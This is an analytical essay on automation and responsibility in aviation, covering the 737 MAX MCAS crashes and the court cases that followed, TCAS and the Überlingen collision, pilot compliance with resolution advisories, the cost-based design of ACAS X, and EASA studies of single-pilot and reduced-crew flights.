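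One of the design factors was a missing warning. Boeing intended every MAX to show an alert when the two sensors disagreed, but because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft whose owners had bought an optional display. Boeing found the error in 2017 and postponed fixing it. With the alert, the crew or the mechanics of the previous flight might have traced the problem to the sensor.

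### Ethiopian Airlines 302 and the cutoff switches

In the weeks after the first crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that regulators, including Ethiopia's, ordered airlines to give pilots written instructions on how to respond to unwanted stabiliser movement, but did not require formal training. A December 2018 FAA analysis estimated that, without a repair, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

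On flight 302 one sensor failed just after take-off, and MCAS started once the flaps were up. The captain only partly countered the first activation, and MCAS then activated again. About 35 seconds after the first activation began, the co-pilot called for using the cutoff switches, which was the main step in the instructions, and the captain agreed.

The cutoff switches stopped MCAS, but they also disconnected the thumb switches and left the stabiliser tilted well towards nose-down. The pilots now had to move it with the hand wheel. The engines were still at take-off power and the aircraft was flying faster than its maximum operating speed, so the air pressed on the tail too hard for the co-pilot to turn the wheel. On earlier 737s, one of the two cutoff switches disabled the automatic trim but left the thumb switches working, whereas on the MAX each switch disabled both.

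About two and a half minutes later, the stabiliser motor had power again, presumably because the crew had turned the switches back on to use the electric trim. They made two very short nose-up corrections. MCAS then activated once more, for about five seconds, and the aircraft went into a dive. The crew could not recover, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off.

The investigators disagreed about the cause. Flightradar24 reports that the Ethiopian authorities named only the activation of MCAS, and that the American NTSB and the French BEA took the highly unusual step of publishing their own comments. The NTSB agreed that MCAS played a part but argued that "appropriate crew management of the event" under the existing procedures would have saved the aircraft. It also called the Ethiopian finding about missing MCAS documents misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to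 every MAX operator four months earlier. The BEA thought that the pilots' poor coordination had mattered even before MCAS first activated.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Ethiopian Airlines belongs to the Ethiopian state, and the NTSB represents the country that built the aircraft. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, the errors the NTSB identified all tended to shift blame from the airline to Boeing. But the NTSB had criticised Boeing's assumptions in 2019, so it is hard to dismiss as the company's defender. Its point about speed is sound, because the hand wheel would have been easier to turn if the crew had reduced thrust.

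### Did the pilots need to know?

Martin Peterson, a philosopher of engineering at Texas A&M University, made the ethical case for disclosure soon after the second crash. Peterson's post on the Blog of the APA, *The Ethical Failures Behind the Boeing Disasters*, compared Boeing to a doctor who operates without informed consent. Because pilots are ultimately responsible for their passengers' safety, Peterson argued, a manufacturer must tell them about every critical system and get their consent to any system that takes control away from them. Peterson accepted that the comparison is imperfect, since engineers seldom meet the people who use their products and cannot foresee every misuse.

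The comparison is also weak because a patient who learns about an operation can refuse it and keep the same doctor, while a pilot who objects to MCAS can only refuse to fly the MAX, which may mean losing a job. Passengers had even less say. The mother of Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old who died on flight 302, told NPR that her daughter had boarded "completely trusting", according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million to family of 737 MAX* (2026). Telling pilots about MCAS would not have given passengers a choice, but it would have given them a crew better able to protect them, so disclosure makes more sense as a duty to inform than as a form of consent.

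The evidence from the Lion Air crash supports that duty, but the Ethiopian Airlines crash shows its limits, because the crew could not save the aircraft even though written instructions had reached the airline. Peterson wrote that pilots were never told about the system, which was true before the first crash but not before the second.

In the University of York's *Accidental autonomy* (2019), the safety engineer John McDermid argued that MCAS was autonomous in effect, because it acted on its own estimate of the stall risk without involving the pilots. He proposed a better test, which is whether the people who have to take over from such a system have the knowledge and time to do so. If pilots ought to do something to keep an aircraft safe, its designers must make sure that they can. The Lion Air crew lacked the knowledge, and the Ethiopian crew had some of it but could not move the stabiliser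 by hand after they used the switches.

### The case for a standard procedure

Defenders of Boeing had a serious argument that pilots did not need to know about the software. Every 737 pilot learns a checklist for runaway stabiliser trim, which includes the cutoff switches, and a pilot can follow it without knowing whether a short circuit or a computer is moving the tail. Two readers argued similarly in comments on Peterson's article. One pointed out that some pilots had identified the malfunction quickly while others never did. The other noted that American airlines flew hundreds of MAX flights a day without a crash, and concluded that the cause was pilot error.

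The American safety record is weak evidence of how well crews could cope when a faulty sensor set off MCAS, because almost none of those flights involved that failure. Investigators know of three flights with this failure, and two of them crashed.

The third flight, from Bali the night before the Lion Air crash, is much better evidence for Boeing's defenders. That crew did not know about MCAS either, and they recovered by using the switches. But they had a third pilot to help, and they used the switches only after MCAS had activated several times. The problem was also hard to recognise. In a typical runaway the stabiliser keeps moving, but MCAS stopped whenever a pilot trimmed, then started again. A false stall warning and contradictory speed readings pointed to other checklists.

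Flight 302 is difficult for both sides of the argument. The pilots recognised the problem and used the switches, as the defenders say a trained crew should. A note in the written instructions said that pilots "can" first use the electric trim to relieve the force on the column, but did not require it. That step probably mattered most, and a simulator session would have taught it far better than a note.

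The procedure could work, but Boeing's safety case required crews to start it within seconds, while facing several alarms, and to succeed almost every time. Nothing in the accident reports supports that much confidence in pilots, whether or not the individual crews made mistakes.

### Who took the blame

Early public statements suggested that the pilots were at fault. A month after the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a press release that picked out details from the Indonesian preliminary report suggesting pilot error and poor maintenance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later found the release misleading, because Boeing had already concluded that MCAS was a safety problem and had begun to redesign it. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million to settle the SEC's case. Neither admitted the findings. In Congress, Representative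 Sam Graves suggested in May 2019 that pilots trained in the United States would have coped.

The pilots might have become another moral crumple zone, as Elish argues the crew of flight 447 did. The second crash made that much less likely, because a different crew at a different airline had met the same fault. Attention moved to Boeing and then to the FAA, which had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. McDermid quotes Mary Schiavo, a former inspector general of the US transport department, as saying of the FAA, "They pretend to inspect, and Boeing pretends to be inspected." The House committee also called the FAA's oversight grossly insufficient.

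Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot, was the only person to stand trial. Prosecutors charged him with fraud for allegedly deceiving the FAA, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. His main defence was that he was a scapegoat for wider failures at Boeing.

### The criminal case against Boeing

The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA. It did not accuse Boeing of causing the deaths, which was the accusation against Airbus and Air France in the French case. The department agreed the same day to defer the prosecution if Boeing paid about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and improved its compliance programme. In the agreement, the department attributed the deception to a small number of employees and cleared senior management of assisting in it.

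Because the charge was fraud on a regulator, the department believed that the people killed in the crashes were not legally victims of the crime, and it had not consulted their families. A judge ruled that the department was wrong and had violated the families' rights, but let the agreement stand.

In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an effective compliance programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024, partly because it let Boeing veto the choice of independent monitor. In May 2025 the department instead signed a non-prosecution agreement. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that under this agreement Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families, and safety and quality measures. The families disagreed about the deal.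 According to the department's figures in Fortune (2025), relatives of 110 victims either supported settling the case before trial or did not oppose the agreement.

O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025 because precedent required him to unless prosecutors had acted in bad faith, and he found no bad faith. But he wrote in *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (2025), a decision of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, that the deal failed to secure the accountability needed to keep the flying public safe. Boeing no longer had to accept a monitor and could choose its own compliance consultant. He also called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious", since Boeing's chief executive had signed a confession to every element of the charge. The government had cited Forkner's acquittal as a sign of the risk. O'Connor answered that the cases differed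 because Forkner, the technical pilot, had blamed Boeing's corporate culture, as did the government's own case against the company.

Some of the families appealed and lost. On 31 March, the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement. The court also found that the Justice Department had consulted the families properly in 2025, and that it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal. Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called the challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. In May, the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

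The appeal judges stated in passing that pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS had caused the crashes. This fairly summarises why the deception mattered, but it is a poor account of the accidents because it leaves out MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and the hand wheel that the Ethiopian co-pilot could not turn.

### The civil cases

Boeing settled most of the families' lawsuits on undisclosed terms. In 2021 it accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash, and the families in that litigation gave up their claim to punitive damages. Later juries only had to decide how much each family should receive.

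The first verdict, in November 2025, was for more than $28 million. In May 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $49.5 million to Samya Stumo's family. Daily Mirror's *US jury awards family of Boeing 737 MAX crash victim $49.5 million* (2026) breaks this down into $21 million for her experience on the flight, $16.5 million for the family's loss of companionship and $12 million for their grief. In August another jury awarded $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, a UN engineer. His widow's lawyer said in BSS's *US jury awards $29 mn damages to Boeing 737 MAX victim's family* (2026) that she had wanted a jury to hold Boeing accountable and did not want to take the company's money directly. Finn's *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash feels* (2026) reports that at that trial she heard Boeing admit full responsibility in open court for the first time.

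These admissions are clearer than anything the French courts obtained from Airbus. They also meant that no civil jury had to decide which managers and engineers knew what, and when. Boeing has accepted responsibility as a company, but no court has convicted it or anyone who worked for it over the crashes.

### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. According to Boeing, the new version of MCAS turns on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilot can counteract with the control column. The sensor-disagreement alert now works on every aircraft. Pilots must also practise in a simulator before they fly the MAX, an expense Boeing had worked to spare its customers.

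The aircraft had always had a second sensor, so no technical obstacle had forced Boeing to rely on one. Comparing the two does have a drawback, since a computer with two conflicting readings cannot tell which is wrong. The new software therefore switches MCAS off when the readings conflict. This leaves the pilot with lighter controls near a stall, which regulators judged much safer than a system acting on bad data.

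European regulators also asked Boeing to develop a third source of angle-of-attack data, calculated from other measurements, so that the computers could identify a faulty sensor. They let pilots pull a circuit breaker to stop a false stall warning, because the constant shaking of the control column had made it harder for the crews in both crashes to think.

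## Collision avoidance: an automated order pilots must obey

Boeing expected pilots to overrule MCAS within seconds if it malfunctioned, but pilots must obey the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). When TCAS predicts a mid-air collision, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed order to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. Pilots must follow this order even if an air traffic controller has told them to do something else. Airlines cannot easily refuse the equipment either. The United States has required TCAS since 1993, and Europe and the Middle East since 2000, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) from the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation authority.

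### How TCAS works

TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. Its normal range is about 14 nautical miles, according to ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter from the UN's civil aviation agency to its member states. The computer tracks how quickly the distance to each aircraft is shrinking and estimates the time until the two are closest. For example, two airliners 7.1 nautical miles apart and closing at 710 knots would be closest in about 36 seconds.

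If the time is short and the vertical gap is small, the crew first gets a traffic advisory, a warning 15 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. The pilots look for the other aircraft and prepare to act. They must not manoeuvre on this warning alone, according to *ATC Matters* (2016), an ACAS II Bulletin from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol. If the danger remains, the resolution advisory follows 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach.

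When both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers coordinate the orders so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The orders are always vertical because TCAS measures the other aircraft's direction too roughly to support a turn. TCAS can strengthen, weaken or reverse an order as the encounter develops. It cannot detect an aircraft that lacks a working transponder.

### The Überlingen collision

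On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. A Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on courses that crossed at right angles, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Both aircraft had working TCAS.

The controller needed to act by 21:33:49 UTC to keep the aircraft properly separated. He was busy with a delayed Airbus at a second workstation and did not tell the Tupolev's crew to descend until a minute after that. Seven seconds after he began speaking, TCAS ordered the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

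The Tupolev's pilots were already starting to descend when a co-pilot with no assigned duties on the flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain, an instructor supervising the pilot at the controls, replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The controller then repeated his instruction and mistakenly told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left.

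The Boeing's captain obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended at almost the same rate. TCAS ordered the Boeing's crew to descend faster and, 14 seconds later, ordered the Tupolev's crew to climb faster. The software could reverse its orders, but only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and these two stayed closer than that. They collided at 34,890 feet near the town of Überlingen, and all 71 people on board died.

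By then the Boeing had descended about 1,100 feet. Ignoring both the controller and TCAS would have been safer than obeying the controller, because if the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would probably have passed several hundred feet below it.

The controller did not know about either advisory, because he depended on the pilots to report them by radio. The Boeing's co-pilot had just left his seat for the lavatory. The crew did not report their descent until 23 seconds after the order, and the controller did not hear the message.

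### Contradictory rules and an earlier warning

The Tupolev crew's manuals did not make clear whether a TCAS advisory or a controller's instruction took priority. The aircraft's flight manual described visual lookout and the controller's instructions as the most important protection against a collision, but it also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory. In its guide, the TCAS manufacturer told pilots to follow advisories but called the system a "backup" to air traffic control. ICAO's procedures let captains use their best judgement. The crew had taken a TCAS course but had never practised responding to an advisory in a simulator.

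A near miss over Japan on 31 January 2001 had already shown the danger of manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS order. A controller mistakenly told one of two wide-bodied airliners to descend, and its captain kept descending after TCAS ordered a climb. The other crew followed their TCAS order to descend. The aircraft narrowly missed each other, but passengers and crew were injured. The Japanese investigators recommended that ICAO strengthen its warnings against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS order, but their report was dated 12 July 2002, 11 days after the Überlingen collision.

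### Who was held responsible

The BFU does not assign blame. It named two immediate causes, the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against its advisory. It also found deeper causes in the contradictory rules and in the management of the Zurich control centre, which for years had tolerated one controller handling all traffic on quiet nights while a colleague rested.

Maintenance made that practice more dangerous on the night of the collision. Technicians had switched off the main telephone system, and the controller did not realise that his screen no longer displayed warnings of conflicts between aircraft. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by phone.

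In February 2004 a man whose wife and two children had died on the Tupolev killed the Zurich controller. It was an extreme example of blame falling on the person nearest the failure. In September 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers at Skyguide, the company that ran the control centre, of negligent homicide and acquitted four other employees. Three of the managers received suspended prison sentences and the fourth a fine.

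A German court ruled in 2006 that Germany was liable to the Tupolev's airline, because the state had no valid legal basis for letting the Swiss company control its airspace. Spanish courts later held manufacturers of the TCAS equipment liable to some of the victims' families.

The Swiss convictions fit the BFU's evidence well. The managers had years to change the staffing, far longer than the minutes the controller had to notice the conflict. The Tupolev's captain made a disastrous choice, but the manuals would have given him a strong defence had he lived. Unlike the French court in the flight 447 case, which punished two companies, the Swiss court punished individuals with power over the working conditions.

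### The duty to obey and its exceptions

In 1997, ICAO's training guidance already told pilots to follow an advisory over a controller's conflicting instruction. After Überlingen, ICAO urged governments to put that priority into airline manuals, and the BFU recommended making it a firm international requirement. *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, gives the current wording, which requires pilots to respond immediately "unless doing so would jeopardize the safety of the aircraft". The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) also describes obedience as an obligation.

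The designers built some of the exceptions into the equipment. TCAS stops issuing orders while a warning about terrain or a sudden wind change is active, because those warnings take precedence. It does not order a descent when the aircraft is less than about 1,100 feet above the ground, and it issues no orders at all below about 1,000 feet.

For other dangers, the pilot must judge whether obeying is safe. But *TCAS Needs Your Help!* (2020), a joint statement by the international pilots' and controllers' federations, IFALPA and IFATCA, tells pilots who reject an advisory never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction, such as by descending when ordered to climb.

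Once a pilot departs from a clearance to follow an advisory, or reports one by radio, the controller is no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others that the manoeuvre affects. A pilot can still refuse an advisory for a good reason, but the FAA warned in 2001 guidance that a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe operation".

### The argument from coordination

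The case for obedience starts with how far an aircraft can move in a short time. A standard order to climb or descend requires a rate of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, which moves the aircraft 500 feet in 20 seconds.

| What the two crews do | Change in vertical separation |
|---|---|
| Both obey opposite orders | 1,000 feet more |
| One obeys and the other stays level | 500 feet more |
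| Both move in the same direction | None |

A pilot who stops to weigh the order can lose much of its benefit, because even a prompt response takes time. *The Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RAs*, a Eurocontrol study (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), allows five seconds for the pilot to begin and about three more for a level aircraft to reach the required rate of climb or descent. A crew therefore needs about 28 seconds' warning to fly at that rate for 20 seconds. With 15 seconds' warning, the aircraft would climb or descend only about 200 feet.

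Neither crew can safely decide alone, because each can predict where the other aircraft will go only if both can be relied on to follow their TCAS orders. A pilot who chooses a different manoeuvre, even for a sensible reason, may go the same way as the other aircraft. According to ICAO's guidance, a crew that ignores an advisory can leave the other aircraft less protected than if the crew's own aircraft had no TCAS, because the other aircraft's computer has already limited its options to fit the coordinated plan.

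This argument covers only encounters in which both aircraft receive an advisory, which were 172 of 1,084 (16%) in Eurocontrol's radar data. In the rest, there was no second order to coordinate with, so the case for obedience depends on whether TCAS has better information than the pilot. The BFU thought it did, and that is convincing for two aircraft closing at 700 knots in the dark. A pilot also cannot tell from the order alone whether the other crew has received one, which is a good reason to treat every advisory as if the other crew had.

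### When an advisory is poorly informed

TCAS predicts an aircraft's path from its current movement and does not take its pilots' intentions into account. If one airliner is climbing quickly towards a level 1,000 feet below another, the software may predict a collision even though the pilots plan to level off in time. This is a common reason for orders to level off, which made up about two-thirds of the advisories in Eurocontrol's 2020 data.

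Turbulence can also cause an unnecessary advisory. The ACAS II Bulletin describes a Boeing 737 in turbulence 1,000 feet above an Airbus A330. The 737 stayed within 100 feet of its level, but TCAS treated its sudden movements as a descent and ordered the 737 to climb and the A330 to descend. Both crews obeyed, passed safely and returned to their levels. Obeying disrupted the flights slightly, but a pilot who dismissed a genuine advisory as false could cause a collision.

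Pilots have a better reason to use discretion when approaching close parallel runways. Smith (2013) notes in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* that TCAS alerts so often on some of these approaches that pilots frequently switch off its orders and keep only the traffic warnings. They make this choice before any conflict occurs, when they have time to consider the runway layout and their airline's procedures. The pilots' and controllers' federations suggest the same setting after an engine failure, when the aircraft may be unable to climb as ordered.

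Terrain and undetected aircraft are harder to plan for. A terrain warning takes priority over a TCAS order, but a pilot may know of an obstacle before that warning sounds, and an aircraft without a transponder may be in the path of the ordered manoeuvre. The safety exception is meant for cases like these. The captain at Überlingen knew of no such danger. He had a second instruction from a person he trusted, and the rule now removes a pilot's choice in that situation.

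### How often pilots obey

Pilots seldom receive an advisory. In a study of more than nine million flight hours over the busiest part of Europe, Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, counted one for every 6,567 hours. They used radar data to check each aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the order:

- 38% had followed it correctly.
- 34% were moving the opposite way.
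- 24% had responded too weakly.
- 4% had overreacted.

When an advisory lasted at least 12 seconds, crews were following it correctly by the 12-second mark in 55% of cases, and in 18% the aircraft was still moving the opposite way.

The 34% figure greatly overstates how often pilots defied the order. In many of these cases, an aircraft was climbing fast when TCAS ordered it to level off. A pilot climbing at 2,100 feet per minute who started to respond after the permitted five seconds would still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute three seconds later. The study would have counted that pilot as moving the opposite way.

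Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method, which allows for reaction time and the aircraft's initial speed. In their 2022 edition, this method classed 55% of responses at eight seconds as correct, 31% as too weak, 9% as absent, 4% as excessive and 1% as opposite. These figures come from the same flights, so they do not show that pilots improved. The researchers wanted recordings from the aircraft themselves to establish which method was better.

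The revised study still found that pilots correctly followed no more than a third of orders to climb or descend, whichever method the researchers used. Pilots also responded incorrectly to more than half of the orders that strengthened or reversed an earlier one, which are often the most urgent. Airline crews responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 40% for business-jet crews. The study did not investigate why crews failed to comply.

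A pilot cannot assume that the other aircraft has a working system, either. In a two-week sample of airline flights, 0.6% had TCAS set to give warnings without orders, probably by mistake in most cases, and another 1.4% had no working TCAS. Disobeying an order is still no better a choice, because obeying adds separation even if the other crew do nothing. Only a crew that did the opposite of its order would cancel the benefit, and that appears to be rare.

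IATA planned to add the second method to its shared airline data dashboard in 2025. Recordings from participating airlines could show whether compliance has changed since Eurocontrol collected its data.

### Letting the autopilot respond

An autopilot can follow an advisory without waiting for a pilot to react. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes a function that prepares the autopilot when a traffic advisory sounds, then flies the aircraft at the vertical speed the resolution advisory requires. Once the conflict is over, the autopilot starts returning to the original altitude. The pilots monitor the manoeuvre and can take over at any time.

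Airbus installs the function on all A350s and A380s and on newly built A320s and A330s. When it published the article, slightly more than 30% of A320-family and A330 aircraft in service had it activated. An Airbus analysis of more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights found that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories. This shows that pilots were willing to use the function, but Airbus did not report how much it improved compliance.

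IATA advises pilots to disconnect the autopilot, although it allows for different airline procedures, while the pilots' and controllers' federations advise leaving it connected on aircraft that can fly the advisory automatically. The federations' advice makes more sense on those aircraft, since slow and weak responses are the main problem in Eurocontrol's data. But automation would not necessarily have saved the Tupolev, because its pilots disconnected the autopilot's vertical control to follow the controller's instruction at the same moment that TCAS issued its climb advisory.

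Airbus has also reduced unnecessary orders with a function that automatically slows an aircraft's climb or descent if a traffic advisory sounds when it is close to its target level. Pilots can do the same by limiting their vertical speed to 1,500 feet per minute over the last 1,000 feet, unless a controller has assigned a different rate.

### ACAS X and the cost of an alert

Engineers wrote the TCAS rules by hand over many years. Kochenderfer (2010) observed that some of the rules had lost their original justification, and proposed calculating the best response from explicit estimates of how likely and how undesirable each outcome is. The FAA sponsored a successor that works this way, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X).

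The main calculation takes place before the software reaches an aircraft. Designers describe the possible positions and speeds of two aircraft and estimate how each situation could develop after every available order. They also assign a numerical penalty to each undesirable event. A computer works backwards through these possibilities to find the choice with the lowest expected total penalty, and stores the results in a table. The calculation allows for uncertainty about how pilots will respond (Holland, 2013). In flight, the system estimates the current situation every second and looks up the penalty for each possible action (Flight Safety Foundation).

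An FAA presentation gives example penalties of 1 for a near collision, 0.01 for an alert, 0.01 for reversing an order and 0.009 for strengthening one, and a reward of 0.0001 when no order is needed. With these values, one near collision is as bad as 100 alerts. The values in the finished system may differ.

Suppose an alert would reduce the chance of a near collision from 3% to 1%. The expected penalty is 0.03 without the alert and 0.02 with it (0.01 for the remaining risk plus 0.01 for the alert itself), so the system should alert. If the alert would reduce the risk only to 2.5%, the penalty with it would be 0.035, so the system should not alert. The full calculation is more complicated because the system can also wait a second and decide again with better information.

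Raising the penalty for an alert means fewer interruptions but more risk that an order comes too late. Avoiding unnecessary alerts also helps safety, since pilots who receive too many may stop trusting the system. Similarly, a high penalty for reversing an order prevents confusing changes of direction but can delay the change that two aircraft descending together need. The FAA's example has no term for the number of people on board, so a cargo aircraft with two pilots counts the same as a full airliner.

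Developers working for the FAA chose and adjusted the costs by testing the resulting tables in simulated encounters. RTCA and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write technical standards for aviation equipment, published a standard for the airliner version in 2018. The developers and standards committees therefore made a morally consequential decision long before any particular encounter. Explicit costs make that decision easier to examine than the old hand-written rules did, but a reviewer still has to test how a small change in one cost affects the orders pilots receive.

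## Flying with one pilot or none at the controls

Automation can hold a course and avoid another aircraft by itself, so manufacturers have asked whether an airliner always needs two pilots at the controls. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), European law requires two pilots on every commercial jet and on any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Travel Tomorrow reports that Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval to leave one pilot alone in the cockpit during cruise.

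### The two proposals

Under "extended minimum-crew operations" (eMCO), two pilots would take off and land together, but one would sleep during cruise while the other flew alone. Airlines now put extra pilots on long flights so that the crew can rest in turn, and eMCO is meant to reduce the number of extra pilots. Pilots may already nap one at a time, but for no more than 45 minutes. The eMCO trials assumed that the resting pilot would be away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up properly and hear a briefing.

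Under "single-pilot operations" (SiPO), only one pilot would be on board from take-off to landing. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, describe four versions:

- Airlines could fly today's aircraft with one pilot. The researchers reject this because the small aircraft that already fly this way meet a lower safety standard than airliners.
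- A flight attendant or another employee could train as a backup, but might struggle to stay proficient.
- Automation could replace the second pilot.
- An operator on the ground could help. Giving each flight its own operator would save no labour, so the realistic version has one operator supervising several flights.

Regulators accept the lower standard for small aircraft partly because fewer people would die in a crash. This decision matters morally, and few passengers know about it. Restricting the lower standard to small aircraft limits the deaths in any one accident, but it gives each person aboard less protection than an airline passenger gets.

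### How the researchers compared one pilot with two

EASA commissioned a study of both ideas from a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. For eMCO, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) lists the situations a crew might meet in cruise, from a routine radio call to a fire, and assesses how each would change if one pilot were asleep. The evidence came from published research, interviews with manufacturers, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. The first, in an A320 simulator, examined fatigue, boredom and "sleep inertia", the grogginess that follows waking, and the second, in an A350 simulator, examined normal flight and equipment failures.

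The manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the equipment that is supposed to make eMCO safe, so the study mostly tested new procedures in existing cockpits. It can show what new equipment would have to do, but not that such equipment is impossible.

The consortium consulted regulators, airlines, air traffic controllers, pilots' unions and three manufacturers. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists no passengers' organisation among the key stakeholders, although passengers would bear the risk and could not choose the size of their crew. The subject became so sensitive that EASA asked the project to stop promoting its website and kept the project away from outside public events.

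### Detecting a pilot who cannot fly

A pilot who falls ill or loses consciousness usually has a colleague in the next seat. In an older simulation cited by Rutten and colleagues, the second pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice a subtle incapacitation, and 90 seconds on average. Rutten and colleagues found no device that could match a person at this. Cameras can track how far a pilot's eyelids close, but may not work in all lighting or through sunglasses. A system that watches for odd control inputs has few inputs to monitor in cruise, when a pilot may not touch anything for long periods. A cabin crew member could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but the pilot could be unconscious for most of that time, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

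American accident data from the 1980s suggest that a second pilot makes a large difference when the other is incapacitated. In charter and other on-demand flying, investigators recorded 32 cases of incapacitation and 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely in every one. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a lone pilot who recovers in time may never appear in an accident database, but the airlines' record is still hard to explain without the second pilot.

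Drowsiness is much more common than sudden illness. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The experiment had few participants, but in a much larger survey, nearly 77% of the European airline pilots who responded reported "microsleeps" in the cockpit in the previous four weeks (Walsh's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026)). The European Cockpit Association (ECA), a pilots' union body, commissioned the analysis, which covered 7,198 responses to a voluntary online poll (EconoTimes' *European Pilot Survey Finds Fatigue Often Goes Unreported* (2026)). Tired pilots were probably more likely to respond, so 77% may be too high for pilots in general.

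Supporters of eMCO could use the same figures to argue that pilots need the extra planned rest it would provide. Rutten and colleagues could not say whether eMCO would leave pilots more or less tired overall.

### Waking the other pilot

If something goes wrong, the pilot at the controls can call the resting pilot back. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes, so the procedure in the trials required the returning pilot to wait before taking part in decisions. Most participants in the A350 experiment found this rule hard to follow, and several considered it unrealistic in an emergency, when a captain woken by an alarm is unlikely to wait.

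In the A320 experiment, crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did without one. This is weaker evidence for eMCO than it sounds, because the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. A sudden loss of cabin pressure would be a harder test. At 35,000 feet, it would leave a sleeping pilot about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness in which to wake up, understand the problem and put on an oxygen mask.

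### Cross-checking

Two pilots also check each other's work. In one simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. This was a single error, but a warning system can easily miss errors like it because nothing on the aircraft has failed.

To reduce the load on a lone pilot, the researchers suggest that crews plan diversions before departure, and that the aircraft start an emergency descent by itself or give the returning pilot a summary of what has happened. In the medical scenario, pilots who ended the rest period early had a lower workload than those who waited. None of these measures replaces a colleague who can question a bad decision.

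The lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, even though healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours on average.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that they could not currently show that eMCO is as safe as today's operations, and that several significant problems would have to be solved before SiPO could match those operations. This leaves the burden of proof with the manufacturers, where it belongs when the people at risk have no say. The researchers also expected little economic benefit from eMCO unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they found no sign that regulators planned to.

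### What regulators and unions did next

EASA accepted the conclusion and shifted its attention to a "smart cockpit", with equipment that reduces workload and monitors the crew's alertness. Manufacturers would first have to prove that the equipment improves safety on flights with two pilots. This order is sensible because a second pilot can catch the equipment's errors while engineers learn how often they occur.

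Progress has since slowed. In January 2025 the agency had already moved its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). By the end of October 2025 it had put the smart-cockpit rules on hold (EASA, 2026, *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)*). Its separate work on rules for artificial intelligence in aviation continues. Developers demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). In the United States, the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*).

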